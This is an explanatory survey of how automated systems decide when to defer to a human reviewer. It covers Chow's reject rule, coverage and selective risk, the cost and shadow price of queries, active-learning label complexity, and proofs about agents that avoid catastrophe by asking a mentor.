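# AI systems that consult a human only on unfamiliar inputs, and the cost of asking

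## When a system asks a person, and what a question costs

Deferral means passing a decision to a person instead of acting on an automated system's own output. A bank's cheque reader processes most cheques alone and sends the illegible ones to a clerk. A screening program clears most of a batch of medical images and sends the rest to a doctor. A coding agent runs ordinary commands but stops for approval before an unusual one. The people who answer, called reviewers, have limited time, so the system does not ask them about everything.

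The idea of having a system defer to a person is older than modern machine learning. C. K. Chow, an engineer at IBM, set out the basic mathematics in a 1970 paper on pattern-recognition machines, reprinted in the anthology *Machine Recognition of Patterns* (1977). Such a system can make an error that nobody notices, called a silent error, or ask so often that the reviewer falls behind, reads carelessly, or costs more than the errors would have. Reducing one kind of failure usually makes the other more likely, so most work on deferral concerns how often the system should ask.

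### The deferral loop

When a scanned cheque arrives, the cheque reader produces its best reading of the amount and computes a score. The score may estimate the probability that the reading is wrong, or it may be a novelty score, which measures how much the input differs from past data. If the score is below a threshold, the program uses its own reading and the payment goes through. If the score is above the threshold, the program sends a query, which is one request for a person's answer, label or approval. The clerk types in the amount, and the program uses that instead. The bank may then add the clerk's answer to the training data so that a later version needs less help with similar handwriting.

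*Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, a survey by Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), uses "predictor" for the part of a system that answers and "rejector" for the part that decides whether to ask a person. The rejector can filter inputs before they reach the predictor. This design works with any predictor, but the rejector can use only the input, so engineers typically use it to catch unfamiliar inputs. A rejector placed after the predictor can also use the predictor's confidence in its answer. In a third design, a single model does both jobs and either answers or refuses.

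*Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared language models that learn during training when to decline a question with models that answer everything and rely on an outside threshold to withhold some answers. Declined questions went unanswered in both cases, not to a human reviewer. With an outside threshold, the operator can change the share of questions answered at any moment. That share was hard to change in models trained to decline. When the researchers retrained one such method with three different rewards for declining, it moved by less than 5 percentage points in eight of nine settings. The difference matters to anyone with a fixed number of reviewers. If half of a bank's clerks were out sick, for example, an outside threshold would let the bank send fewer questions to the rest.

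### Three reasons to ask

A person's answer can help the system with later inputs. In active learning, the system chooses which examples a person should label so that a model learns from fewer labels. Asking about an input can be worthwhile even though an error on it may hardly matter, if a thousand similar inputs will follow.

A query can also prevent an error on the current input. This is the aim of selective prediction, in which the system answers only when its confidence passes a threshold and abstains otherwise. The decision to abstain depends only on the system's own chance of being wrong, on the assumption that someone will deal sensibly with the inputs it leaves unanswered.

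Learning to defer drops that assumption. It trains a predictor together with a rule that compares the predictor with a person and decides which should answer. A system that gets 30% of some kind of case wrong should still answer those cases itself if the available person gets 40% of them wrong.

The three reasons for asking a person do not always apply to the same input. When a photograph of a mole is badly blurred, the system's confidence is low, so selective prediction calls for abstaining. But the dermatologist cannot read the photograph either, so handing it over gains nothing. Labelling it would also do little to improve the model because, as Hendrickx and colleagues point out, more training data will not help where the input does not determine the answer. With a sharp photograph of a rare condition, all three reasons favour asking.

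A model's judgment of whether it can answer a question can sometimes guide both delegation and training. In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) trained models to decide, before attempting a question, whether to solve it or delegate it to a stronger system. Untrained models tended to overestimate their own ability. After reinforcement learning, a model with 4 billion parameters made the right choice on 87.8% of mathematics questions. The researchers also used these choices to pick training examples near or beyond the model's ability, which is close to active learning. Because the helper was a stronger model, the signal did not have to account for the possibility that the helper would do worse.

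### Novelty, uncertainty and stakes

Familiar inputs can be hard to classify, and a system can be confident about unfamiliar ones. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) shows this with classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Many ImageNet pictures contain several objects, any of which could supply the label. The classifiers were markedly uncertain about these pictures, although they came from the same source as the training data. The classifiers were as confident about pictures of striped textures, a category from outside ImageNet, as about familiar photographs. A system that consulted a person only when its uncertainty passed a threshold would therefore ask about the familiar pictures with several objects and not about the unfamiliar textures.

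Inputs drawn from a different source than the training data are out-of-distribution, or OOD. Plenty of them are harmless. Li and colleagues give the examples of typed digits after training on handwritten ones, and of images from a different hospital. The right label has not changed, and a good classifier should simply get these right. A novelty score that worked perfectly would flag every one. (How well real novelty detectors work is a matter for benchmark tests.)

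The stakes of a decision are also separate from the system's confidence and the novelty of the input. Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026) contrast a slip in a practice algebra problem with a wrong medication dose in *UtilityBench*. A system could be 90% sure of both answers, but only the dose would be worth a pharmacist's time. A film recommender can do almost no damage when it handles its first Icelandic western, while a hospital program could kill someone when it fills its ten-thousandth routine order for a blood thinner.

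Lei and colleagues also tested whether language models take stakes into account when told to. Their benchmark has 15,000 questions, half of which call for a refusal, and each carries a penalty for getting it wrong. Other language models set the penalties by comparing questions, and their ranking agreed fairly well with that of 25 human annotators (a rank correlation of 0.71). The researchers gave four models either a plain hint that refusing was allowed or an instruction to weigh the risk of each question before answering. On a utility scale from 0 to 1, DeepSeek V4 Flash scored slightly higher with the risk instruction than with the hint (0.75 against 0.73), but Qwen3.7 Plus scored much lower (0.67 against 0.77). On this evidence, an operator who cares about stakes should write them into the rule for asking and not rely on the model to judge them.

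### Chow's reject rule

Chow's rule assumes a system that gives each possible answer a probability. The system accepts the most probable answer if that answer's probability is at least 1 − t, and otherwise rejects the input. Rejected inputs go to what Chow called exceptional handling, such as a rescan or manual inspection. The rule therefore amounts to asking whenever the most probable answer's chance of being wrong exceeds t.

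The threshold t comes from costs:

t = (cost of rejecting − cost of a correct answer) / (cost of an error − cost of a correct answer)

If correct answers cost nothing, the threshold t is the cost of rejecting divided by the cost of an error. The expected cost of acting is the probability of an error times the cost of an error, while the cost of rejecting is fixed. The system should choose the option with the lower expected cost, which means rejecting when the probability of an error is above t.

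For two classes and a rejection cost of 0.2 (with an error costing 1), the system answers only when one class has a probability above 0.8. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the exact probability above that threshold doesn't matter, so 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision. A query is never worth making if it costs more than half as much as an error, because the more likely of two classes always has a probability of at least one half.

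Chow also worked out how many additional rejections it takes to remove one error. If the operator lowers t slightly, the newly rejected inputs have an error probability of about t, so each additional rejection removes about t errors. At t = 20%, five more rejections remove one error. At t = 1%, it takes a hundred. Each additional query therefore prevents fewer errors as t falls, which matched what engineers already knew from practice.

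The operator can therefore calculate the error rate without checking any answers, by adding up these small steps from a record of how the reject rate changes with the threshold. This was useful in 1970 because people had to find errors by inspection, while the machine could count its own rejections. The method works only if the probabilities are right.

### Coverage, selective risk and calibration

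Later work describes the same trade-off with two quantities. Coverage is the share of inputs that the system handles without asking, and selective risk is the error rate on those inputs. The query rate is one minus coverage. Under Chow's rule, if the probabilities are correct, selective risk cannot exceed t.

The risk–coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) describes the usual method, applied to cervical smear images: keep the most confident share of the predictions, defer the rest, measure the error rate among those kept, and repeat for every possible share. Risk falls with coverage if the confidence score is good, but a useless score gives a flat curve, because deferring cases at random leaves the error rate unchanged. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026) uses this random baseline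 in chemistry. Researchers often summarize the curve by the area under it, where smaller is better.

The curve helps readers avoid the common mistake of comparing models at different levels of coverage. Zhang and colleagues imagine one model that answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, and another that answers 80% and gets 90% right. The first makes fewer errors and the second gives far more correct answers, but neither fact shows which is better at selecting which questions to answer. The second model might also reach 99% if it answered only the 5% of questions it was most confident about.

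An operator can set the threshold by assigning a cost to each query, by capping selective risk and maximizing coverage, or by setting a minimum coverage and minimizing selective risk. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2023), in *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers*, proved that all three lead to the same kind of rule, differing only in where the cut-off falls. The system ranks inputs by expected loss, accepts those below the cut-off and rejects those above it, and may choose at random for inputs exactly at the cut-off. Setting a minimum coverage limits the query rate, which suits an office that can't say what a query costs but knows how many its staff can handle. *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019) credits Chow with solving this version in 1957.

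The methods differ in whether they need a calibrated score, meaning one that can be read as a probability, so that about 5% of the inputs marked "5% chance of error" are errors. *ShiftGuard* (2026), a study of image classifiers, treats calibration as separate from how well a score ranks errors. For example, a system that reports exactly half the true error probability for every input still ranks the inputs perfectly. The mistake does no harm if the reviewer takes the hundred highest scores each day, but if the operator applies Chow's rule with a threshold of 2%, the system doesn't ask until the true error probability reaches 4%. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that Chow's rule is not optimal when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposed separate thresholds for different classes. For language models, *Entropy Alone is Insufficient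 for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) measures the practical consequence of such errors as the gap between the selective risk an operator aims for and the risk that results.

### What a query costs

Each query takes up the reviewer's time and makes the customer, patient or vehicle wait for an answer. A reviewer who breaks off other work to answer it has to find their place again afterwards. Each query also takes attention from the others in the queue, so a pointless one makes a careless answer to the next more likely. Chow's formula represents all of this with a single number, which stays the same however many queries the reviewer has already answered that day. Some newer models, including *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026), let the reviewer's performance change with workload. Others treat review as the limit on production. In *Joint Optimization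 of Human Headcount and Stochastic AI Resource Capacity* (2026), a firm with more reviewers can safely ship more AI output.

In a hypothetical example, an error costs 200, a query costs 2, and the reviewer is wrong 1% of the time. The expected cost of asking is then 4, which is 2 for the query plus 1% of 200 for the reviewer's mistakes. The expected cost of acting alone is 200 times the system's error probability.

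| System's error probability | Cost of acting alone | Cost of asking | Saving from asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2 | 4 | −2 |
| 2% | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 3% | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| 5% | 10 | 4 | 6 |
| 20% | 40 | 4 | 36 |

Asking is worthwhile when the error probability exceeds 2%. With a perfect reviewer the break-even point would be 1%, so reviewer mistakes account for half of the 2%. If rushing raised the reviewer's error rate to 3%, asking would cost 8 and the break-even point would double to 4%. The break-even point falls if the answer also improves the system. If each label prevented later errors that would have cost 1, asking would cost 3 and the break-even point would be 1.5%.

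A query budget limits the number of queries or the reviewer time available in a period. Suppose 1,000 inputs arrive in a day, 120 of them have an error probability above 2%, and the reviewer can answer only 40 queries. The best use of those queries is on the 40 riskiest inputs. If that puts the threshold at 5%, the next input in line has an error probability just below 5%. Acting on it has an expected cost of about 10, while asking would cost 4, so one more query would save about 6.

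That 6 is what economists call the shadow price of the budget, the value of loosening the limit by one unit. *Optimal Policy Learning under Budget and Coverage Constraints* (2026) interprets the multiplier that enforces a spending limit in its equations the same way. The operator could drop the cap and charge the system 8 for each query, the real cost of 2 plus the shadow price of 6, and the system would ask about the same 40 inputs. For a manager considering overtime, the next query is worth up to 8.

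The shadow price of 6 applies only to the next query. If the 80 inputs left out have an average error probability of 3%, asking about all of them would save 2 each, or 160 a day, far less than 80 times 6. The shadow price falls as capacity grows, and it reaches zero once the reviewer can handle every input with an error probability above 2%.

If errors differ in cost, a single threshold on error probability is wrong. By the same calculation, the system should ask when the expected loss that the reviewer would prevent exceeds 8. The threshold is still 5% for an error costing 200, but it is 1.4% for one costing 2,000 and 41% for one costing 20.

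Lei and colleagues derive a similar rule for language models, in which needless refusals draw on a shared budget for follow-up help and so carry a shadow price. They set this price at 2, on a scale where a correct answer earns 1, then varied it from 0 to 64 to test their ranking of 20 models. The ranking barely changed between 0.5 and 4 but shifted substantially from 16 upwards, because a high shadow price favours models that attempt more of the answerable questions. The better model to deploy can therefore depend on how busy the people providing follow-up help are.

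## Proofs about how few questions are enough

The calculations so far treated the system's error probabilities as fixed. But a system that learns from the reviewer's answers makes fewer errors over time, so it should need to ask less. Theorists have proved results about how much less. A learner's label complexity is the number of labels it must request to reach a given error rate.

Labelling data can take a great deal of human work. ImageNet's roughly 15 million labelled photographs took 48,940 annotators more than two years (Zhu, 2023, *Interactive Machine Learning*).

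### Binary search

Suppose a clerk can read a scanned cheque exactly when its sharpness, on a scale from 0 to 1, is above an unknown cut-off. A program has thousands of scans spread evenly over the scale and must learn to predict which ones the clerk can read. If it shows the clerk cheques at random, it learns only that the cut-off lies between the sharpest cheque the clerk couldn't read and the least sharp one the clerk could. To misjudge at most one cheque in 1,000, it needs the clerk's answers on about 1,000 cheques.

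A program that chooses its questions can start by asking about a cheque at 0.5. If the clerk can read it, the cut-off is lower, so the program asks next about a cheque at 0.25. If not, it asks about one at 0.75. Each answer halves the range, so ten answers narrow it to 1/1,024 of the scale. In general, binary search needs on the order of log(1/ε) labels to reach an error rate of ε, while random sampling needs on the order of 1/ε (Price and Zhou, 2023, *A Competitive Algorithm for Agnostic Active Learning*). For an error rate of one in a million, binary search needs about 20 labels and random sampling about a million.

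The same idea works for other kinds of rule. The learner starts with a list of candidate rules, called a hypothesis class, and crosses off those that conflict with an answer. It then asks about the input that splits the remaining rules most evenly. Sanjoy Dasgupta showed in 2004 that if any method can find the right rule among N candidates with m questions, this greedy method needs at most on the order of m × log N. Price and Zhou proved that finding a strategy much closer to the best possible is NP-hard in general, so a fast way of doing it is unlikely to exist.

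Most theoretical work uses a simpler method called disagreement-based learning. The learner picks its questions at random from the inputs on which the surviving rules disagree, as Katz-Samuels, Zhang and colleagues describe it in *Improved Algorithms for Agnostic Pool-based Active Classification*. This can waste many questions. Price and Zhou give an example with 1,024 candidate rules and 1,034 possible inputs. The labels of ten inputs encode the number of the correct rule in binary, and the other 1,024 labels encode it in unary, which is far less informative per label. For every input, at least two rules disagree about the label, so a random pick selects one of the ten useful inputs only about 1% of the time. A learner that looked for the most informative inputs would finish in ten questions.

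### Why richer rules need more labels

Suppose an engineer wants to find the narrow band of speeds at which a machine part rattles. If a test at half speed produces no rattle, the band could be on either side, so the engineer cannot yet use binary search. If the band covers a thousandth of the range, the engineer may need about 1,000 tests to find one speed within it. Binary search can then find the band's two ends quickly.

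Hanneke and Yang (2014), in *Minimax Analysis of Active Learning*, use the star number to measure how hard it is to learn a rule from few questions. A set of inputs counts towards it if some rule in the class has, for each input in the set, a rival in the class that gives a different answer on that input and the same answer on the others. The star number is the size of the largest such set. Each question rules out only one rival, so ruling them all out takes a question about every input in the set. The star number is 2 for cut-offs on a line and infinite for bands that can have any width. If the band must cover at least a tenth of the range, the star number is between 20 and 22.

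When labels contain no errors, label complexity grows roughly with log(1/ε) if the star number is finite. If the star number is infinite, label complexity grows with 1/ε in the worst case, as it does for random sampling. The star number is infinite even for classifiers as simple as a straight line in two dimensions. But the worst case occurs only with an unfavorable distribution of inputs. For flat boundaries through inputs spread evenly over a sphere, researchers have proved savings nearly as large as those of binary search.

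### Why noisy labels need more still

A single wrong answer can also make binary search fail. If the clerk misreads the first cheque, the program uses its other nine questions to search the wrong half of the scale. Asking about that cheque again helps if the mistake was a random slip, but not if a smudge makes the cheque illegible despite its sharpness.

Price and Zhou's algorithm handles such errors in two ways. When a rule conflicts with an answer, the algorithm multiplies the rule's weight by about 0.82 instead of eliminating the rule, so a good rule can recover from a few bad labels. It also spreads its questions over many informative inputs, because errors concentrated on the single most informative input could otherwise mislead it every time.

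No algorithm can avoid the cost of noise entirely. In the agnostic setting, the learner assumes nothing about where the errors fall, and even the best rule in the class has some error rate η. To get within ε of that rate, any active learner needs at least on the order of

d × η² / ε²

labels. Here d is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that the rules in the class can label in every possible way. Random sampling needs about d × η / ε². If the best rule is wrong 10% of the time and the learner wants to be within 0.1 percentage points of it, then leaving out constants and logarithms, the active learner needs 10,000 labels per unit of d and random sampling needs 100,000. Choosing the questions saves a factor of ten, where it saved a factor of 100 in the noise-free cheque example at the same accuracy.

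For a long time nobody knew whether even this smaller saving was possible for every class of rules. *Active Learning via Regression Beyond Realizability* (2025) summarized earlier research as showing that active learning cannot, in general, do much better than random sampling when the noise is arbitrary. Later that year, Hanneke proved in *Agnostic Active Learning Is Always Better Than Passive Learning* that active learning always does better. For every class, the leading term in the number of labels is smaller by a factor proportional to η. The larger savings of binary search are possible only when the noise is small compared with the accuracy the learner is aiming for.

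Zhu's algorithm restores the exponential savings in labels, without assuming that the noise is low, by letting the learner abstain. A learner that asks wherever it is uncertain tends to request labels for noisy inputs, because the most uncertain inputs are those whose labels are close to a coin flip. Finding out whether such an input's label is positive 50.1% or 49.9% of the time can take a great many labels and hardly improves the predictions. Zhu's algorithm can abstain on these inputs instead, for a penalty slightly smaller than the one for guessing. A system that can permanently hand the hardest cases to a person therefore needs fewer labels to learn the rest.

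### Learners that are never wrong

*Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) introduced a stricter kind of learner. The learner does not control the order of its inputs. For each one, it must either predict accurately or say "I don't know", in which case it finds out the answer. Theorists judge it by how often it says "I don't know". The framework suits reinforcement learning, where a learner's actions affect which examples it sees next.

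If a learner has a finite list of candidate rules, one of which is correct, it can avoid mistakes by predicting only when all the remaining rules agree and otherwise saying "I don't know". Each time it says this, the answer it then receives eliminates at least one rule, but possibly only one. If there are 1,000 possible cut-offs for the cheques, and the cheques arrive in order from blurriest to sharpest, the learner may have to say "I don't know" 999 times. A learner that always predicted with the majority of the remaining rules would make at most nine mistakes, because each mistake eliminates at least half of them.

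Allowing the learner one mistake greatly reduces how often it must say "I don't know". It can say this only when each side of a disagreement has at least 32 rules, and otherwise go with the majority. Each "I don't know" then eliminates at least 32 rules, so this can happen at most 31 times. If the majority turns out to be wrong, at most 31 rules remain, and from then on the learner can say "I don't know" whenever they disagree. In total, it says "I don't know" at most about 60 times.

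These counts depend on when the learner sees the right answer. *Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections* (2026) includes a setting where the learner sees the label only if it makes a prediction. Deferral to a person is the opposite, since the label comes when the system asks instead of predicting. Learning directly from the revealed labels fails in the paper's setting because they come only from rounds where the learner chose to predict. The proposed algorithm stores every input without its label and uses labels only after mistakes, to eliminate candidate rules. A deployed system that sees labels only when it asks also learns from a skewed sample, because it gets labels only for the cases it found hard.

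El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, studied classifiers that learn from a fixed training set and may then abstain. If the labels contain no errors and the correct rule is in the class, a classifier that abstains wherever the rules that fit the training data disagree is right every time it answers. In the cheque example, 1,000 random labels leave a gap of about 0.2% of the scale around the cut-off. The classifier abstains inside the gap, so its coverage is about 99.8% and its selective risk is zero.

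For the rattling part, the same method can be useless. If none of the engineer's tests produced a rattle, a narrow enough band of rattling speeds could still lie at any untested speed, so the classifier would have to abstain at all of them. Hanneke and Yang found that, in the worst case, the quantity that governs coverage in this kind of selective classification equals the star number. The classes of rules that make active learning hard therefore also make perfect selective classification hard.

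When labels are noisy, a classifier cannot be perfect, but it can aim to agree with the best rule in its class. Wiener and El-Yaniv, in *Agnostic Selective Classification*, proved that a classifier can agree with that rule on every input it answers, while the region where it abstains shrinks as the training data grow. The exact method is computationally hard, so they tested an approximation, which consistently beat the usual approach of rejecting inputs close to the decision boundary.

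### Mistakes that cannot be undone

The never-wrong guarantees depend on a correct rule and noise-free labels. Without those, most results in learning theory allow mistakes as long as they become rare on average. That standard makes little sense when a single mistake can kill someone. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) models a system that must learn on the job without ever making an irreparable error, called a catastrophe.

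At each of T steps, the agent sees an input and either acts or queries a mentor. Its payoff is the probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step, given that none has happened yet. The agent tries to maximize the product of the payoffs, which is its probability of avoiding catastrophe for all T steps. Small risks add up quickly over many steps. An agent that is 99.9% safe each day has only a 37% chance of lasting 1,000 days. For a 99% chance, its daily risk would have to be about one in 100,000.

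The mentor always answers from a fixed policy π, which assigns an action to every input. The agent's regret is the mentor's probability of avoiding catastrophe minus the agent's:

regret = ∏ μₜ(xₜ, π(xₜ)) − ∏ μₜ(xₜ, yₜ)

Here xₜ is the input at step t, yₜ is the agent's action and μₜ is the payoff. Plaut and colleagues want both the total regret and the share of steps with a query to approach zero as T grows. The agent never sees its payoffs, because in real life people see whether a disaster happened but not how likely it was.

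An agent that cannot experiment has to transfer what the mentor taught it from one input to another. The assumption that makes this possible is called local generalization:

|μₜ(x, π(x)) − μₜ(x, π(x′))| ≤ L × ‖x − x′‖

If the agent faces input x and copies what the mentor did on another input x′, its payoff differs from that of the mentor's own choice for x by at most a constant L times the distance between the inputs. So an action that was safe in a similar situation is probably safe in this one.

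### Why the agent can still fail

Plaut and colleagues proved that no algorithm succeeds in general, even with a perfect mentor and local generalization. If the share of steps on which the agent asks the mentor approaches zero, the worst-case regret approaches 1, which means that catastrophe is nearly certain for the agent while the mentor is completely safe.

The proof divides the inputs, which are numbers between 0 and 1, into equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe and the other is slightly dangerous, and a separate coin flip decides which. The danger is greatest in the middle of a section and falls to zero at its edges, which keeps the payoffs smooth enough for local generalization even when the safe action changes from one section to the next. A query reveals the safe action only for its own section, so the agent can only guess in sections where it hasn't asked.

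The number of sections must be large enough that the agent can't query every one, but smaller than the number of steps. If there were as many sections as steps, each would be so narrow that a wrong guess would do almost no harm, and the agent would have a reasonable chance of surviving even if it guessed wrong every time. The proof therefore uses the square root of the product of the number of queries and the number of steps.

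For example, suppose L is 1 and an agent makes 10,000 queries in a million steps. At least 90,000 of the 100,000 sections then get no query. The agent guesses wrong about 450,000 times, and each wrong guess carries an average risk of one in 400,000, so its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 32%. If the horizon grows to a billion steps and the agent makes a million queries, that chance falls to about 2%.

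The result holds even if the agent knows L and the whole input sequence in advance, because the mentor's policy can be arbitrarily complicated, with an unrelated answer in every section.

### An algorithm that asks about unfamiliar inputs

The positive result therefore restricts the mentor. The agent knows a class of policies that contains the mentor's, and the class has a finite VC dimension. The inputs must also be "smooth", meaning that no small region of inputs is too likely to come up. (Alternatively, an adversary may choose the inputs freely if the class has a finite Littlestone dimension, a stricter measure of complexity.) The algorithm has a parameter ε, which the designer sets according to the number of steps T and the number of dimensions n that describe an input. It works as follows:

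1. The agent replaces the class with a finite set of policies that approximates it, and gives each policy a weight of 1.
2. At each step it queries the mentor with probability 1/√(εT), however familiar the input is.
3. After one of these random queries, it reduces the weight of every policy that disagrees with the mentor's answer, and selects a policy that fits the answer as well as possible.
4. On steps without a random query, it selects a policy at random, favouring those with more weight.
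5. It looks up the action that the selected policy recommends, and searches its record of past cases for the nearest input on which the mentor took that same action. If the distance is greater than ε^(1/n), it queries the mentor, copies the answer and adds the case to the record.
6. If the distance is smaller, it takes the recommended action.

The weights and random choices come from Hedge, a standard online learning algorithm. Hedge normally receives the right answer after every step, so Plaut and colleagues use a version that updates only after random queries. These queries sample all kinds of inputs, including familiar ones that the distance check would never send to the mentor.

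The distance check counts only cases in which the mentor took the action the agent is considering. If a driving agent is about to overtake a lorry, the check ignores a record of the mentor waiting behind a lorry on the same road, because that is no evidence that overtaking is safe. It counts a nearby case in which the mentor did overtake as evidence, and local generalization limits how misleading that case can be.

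In the proof, Hedge keeps the number of mistakes to about εT, and the distance check limits the loss from each mistake to L × ε^(1/n). Regret is at most the number of mistakes times the loss from each. A smaller ε therefore reduces regret but makes both kinds of query more frequent. With the ε that Plaut and colleagues recommend, regret shrinks like T^(−1/(2n+1)) and the number of queries grows like T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)).

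For a million steps and one-dimensional inputs, ε is 0.0001. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the agent makes about 100,000 random queries and 100 mistakes. Each mistake adds at most 0.0001 to the regret, so the regret is 0.01. With ten dimensions, the agent makes about 720,000 queries and only two mistakes. But its nearest past case may be 0.27 away, so each mistake can do far more harm, and the regret is 0.52.

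### Later rates and the number of dimensions

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) replaced this proof with a more general one, in which any learner that works well when mistakes are harmless can take the place of Hedge. The new proof also makes better use of the fact that the policy class includes the mentor's own policy, which never disagrees with the mentor. The table compares the published rates for a million steps, again without constants and logarithms. Regret in the table is the sum of the payoffs lost, because the 2025 paper redefines the product version with logarithms.

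| Dimensions | Queries (2024) | Regret (2024) | Queries (2025) | Regret (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | 0.01 | 32,000 | 0.03 |
| 2 | 250,000 | 0.06 | 100,000 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 530,000 | 0.28 | 320,000 | 0.32 |
| 10 | 720,000 | 0.52 | 530,000 | 0.53 |

The newer settings use fewer queries and allow somewhat more regret. The general form of the 2025 theorem also lets a designer choose a different balance. With one dimension and 100,000 queries, half random and half triggered by the distance check, the regret bound falls to about 0.0004, one twenty-fifth of the 2024 figure. With ten dimensions and 720,000 queries, the best split lowers the bound only from 0.52 to about 0.50.

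The agent has to ask more questions when its inputs have more dimensions, because it needs a past case near every input it might meet, and the number of cases needed to cover a space grows exponentially with its dimensions. At the published 2025 rate, an agent with one-dimensional inputs gets its query rate down to 10% after 10,000 steps, while one with ten-dimensional inputs needs 10²² steps. Neural networks commonly represent their inputs with hundreds of dimensions.

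Among the missing factors, the logarithm alone is about 14 at a million steps, which raises the ten-dimensional regret bound well above 1. Regret in the product version can never exceed 1, so the bound then guarantees nothing. These are worst-case limits, and an agent might do much better on ordinary inputs, but the theorem does not guarantee this.

### When actions change what comes next

In the 2024 model, the agent's performance at each step depends on the input at that step, and the agent and mentor are compared on the same inputs. But a real agent's choices affect where it ends up. Theorists represent this with a Markov decision process, in which each action leads to a new state with some probability. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics* extends the guarantee to this setting, including environments with states the agent can't leave.

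The paper illustrates the difficulty with a choice between two untried actions. One leads to Heaven, a state with high rewards forever, and the other leads to Hell, a state with low rewards forever. The agent cannot tell by reasoning which is which. Many earlier theories avoid the problem by assuming that the agent can always recover or start again. Others only require the agent to do as well as possible from wherever it is, so an agent that enters Hell counts as a success because nothing it does there makes a difference.

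Plaut and colleagues instead run the mentor and the agent separately from the same starting point and compare their total rewards. The proof splits the difference into the loss from the agent taking worse actions than the mentor would in the same states and the loss from the agent reaching worse states. Local generalization, applied to the probabilities of reaching each next state, limits how far the agent's path can drift from the mentor's. The total regret is at most T + 1 times the summed regret of the catastrophe problem, and the algorithm needs no changes.

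Both the total regret and the number of queries then grow like T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). With rewards between 0 and 1, a million steps and one dimension, the bound on the agent's loss relative to the mentor is about 32,000 units of reward, or 3% of the maximum. With ten dimensions, it is 53%. The average loss per step still approaches zero as the number of steps grows. According to the 2025 paper, this may be the first proof that an agent can perform well and gradually stop needing help in an unfamiliar environment with infinitely many states, where some mistakes are permanent and the agent can never start over.

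Some systems have nobody to ask. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Plaut, 2025) studies such an agent, which can either follow a baseline policy or do nothing. It tries the policy only when it can guarantee that a mistake would not be catastrophic, which roughly means on inputs close to what it already knows. This works only where doing nothing is safe, so it could suit a trading program, which can skip a trade, but not a surgical robot halfway through an operation.

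### Asking when plausible models disagree

A Bayesian agent starts with a prior, which gives a probability to each of many possible models of the world or the mentor, and updates those probabilities as it learns. It asks when models that are still plausible lead to different actions, so it does not need a measure of distance.

Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter proposed an agent of this kind in 2020. It judges each plan by how well the plan would turn out under the worst of a set of plausible world models. This pessimism discourages the agent from trying anything new, so it relies on a mentor to explore. The probability that it defers to the mentor approaches zero over time, while its performance comes to match or exceed the mentor's. According to Plaut and colleagues, this performance guarantee measures how well the agent does only from whatever situation it has ended up in.

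Cohen, Hutter and Nanda applied similar caution to imitation. Their agent takes each action with the lowest probability that any plausible model of the mentor assigns to it, and asks the mentor with the remaining probability. Suppose one model predicts that the mentor would brake with probability 0.9 and swerve with probability 0.1, and another predicts 0.6 and 0.4. The agent brakes with probability 0.6, swerves with probability 0.1 and asks with probability 0.3. If the models agreed exactly, it would never ask. Because the agent never takes an action more often than any plausible model predicts the mentor would, it is unlikely to cause events that the mentor would almost never have caused.

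Vanessa Kosoy's delegative reinforcement learning, published in 2019, gives a guarantee about reward in environments with irreversible mistakes. It requires a mentor who takes only safe actions and has some chance of taking the best one. The agent can then eventually outperform the mentor, whereas the algorithms of Plaut and colleagues aim only to match it. Kosoy also assumes finitely many states and hypotheses, and the regret bound grows in proportion to the number of states. An agent can in principle ask about every state if there are finitely many, but this is impossible for a robot that never sees exactly the same scene twice.

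The main weakness of the Bayesian approach is its prior. If the agent doesn't consider the true model or a good approximation of it, its models can all agree on a wrong answer, and it will not ask. Updating the probabilities also becomes impractical when there are many complicated models. Plaut and colleagues avoided Bayesian methods for this reason, though they suggested it would be premature to abandon them. An agent that uses a distance check can similarly fail to ask when two inputs look close but call for different actions.

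### What the mentor and the distance must provide

All the mentor results compare the agent with a mentor who answers immediately, never tires and never runs out of time. In the one-dimensional case from 2024, 100,000 queries at one minute each would take a person about 1,700 hours. The mentor must answer the last query as carefully as the first. (Experiments on real reviewers have measured how far people fall short of this.)

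The mentor must also be very safe, because low regret only means that the agent is nearly as safe as the mentor. A mentor with a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe at each step has a 37% chance of getting through a million steps without one. An agent with a regret of 0.01 would have a 36% chance. Plaut and colleagues suggest that it may be better not to automate a task if no mentor is almost always safe at it.

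A single mistake by the mentor can do lasting damage because the algorithm permanently records each answer from a distance-triggered query. If the mentor approves a dangerous action, the distance check will then treat that action as familiar for every nearby input. The proofs rule this out by assuming that the mentor's answers always follow one policy in the known class and satisfy local generalization.

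The distance measure also has to be meaningful. Plaut and colleagues give the example of spots on an X-ray. A 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot usually carry a similar risk of cancer, but if the risk jumped at exactly 3 mm, a measure based on size alone would treat two very different cases as similar. The agent does not need to know how the measure works, as long as it is given the distance to the nearest relevant case. But the proofs assume that this distance is always exactly right. The 2025 paper compares that to having a perfect detector of out-of-distribution inputs, which real novelty scores are not. The assumption cannot just be dropped, because without local generalization, avoiding catastrophe is impossible even with smooth inputs and a policy class of finite VC dimension.

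## Mathematical models of deferral to a costly, busy and tiring reviewer

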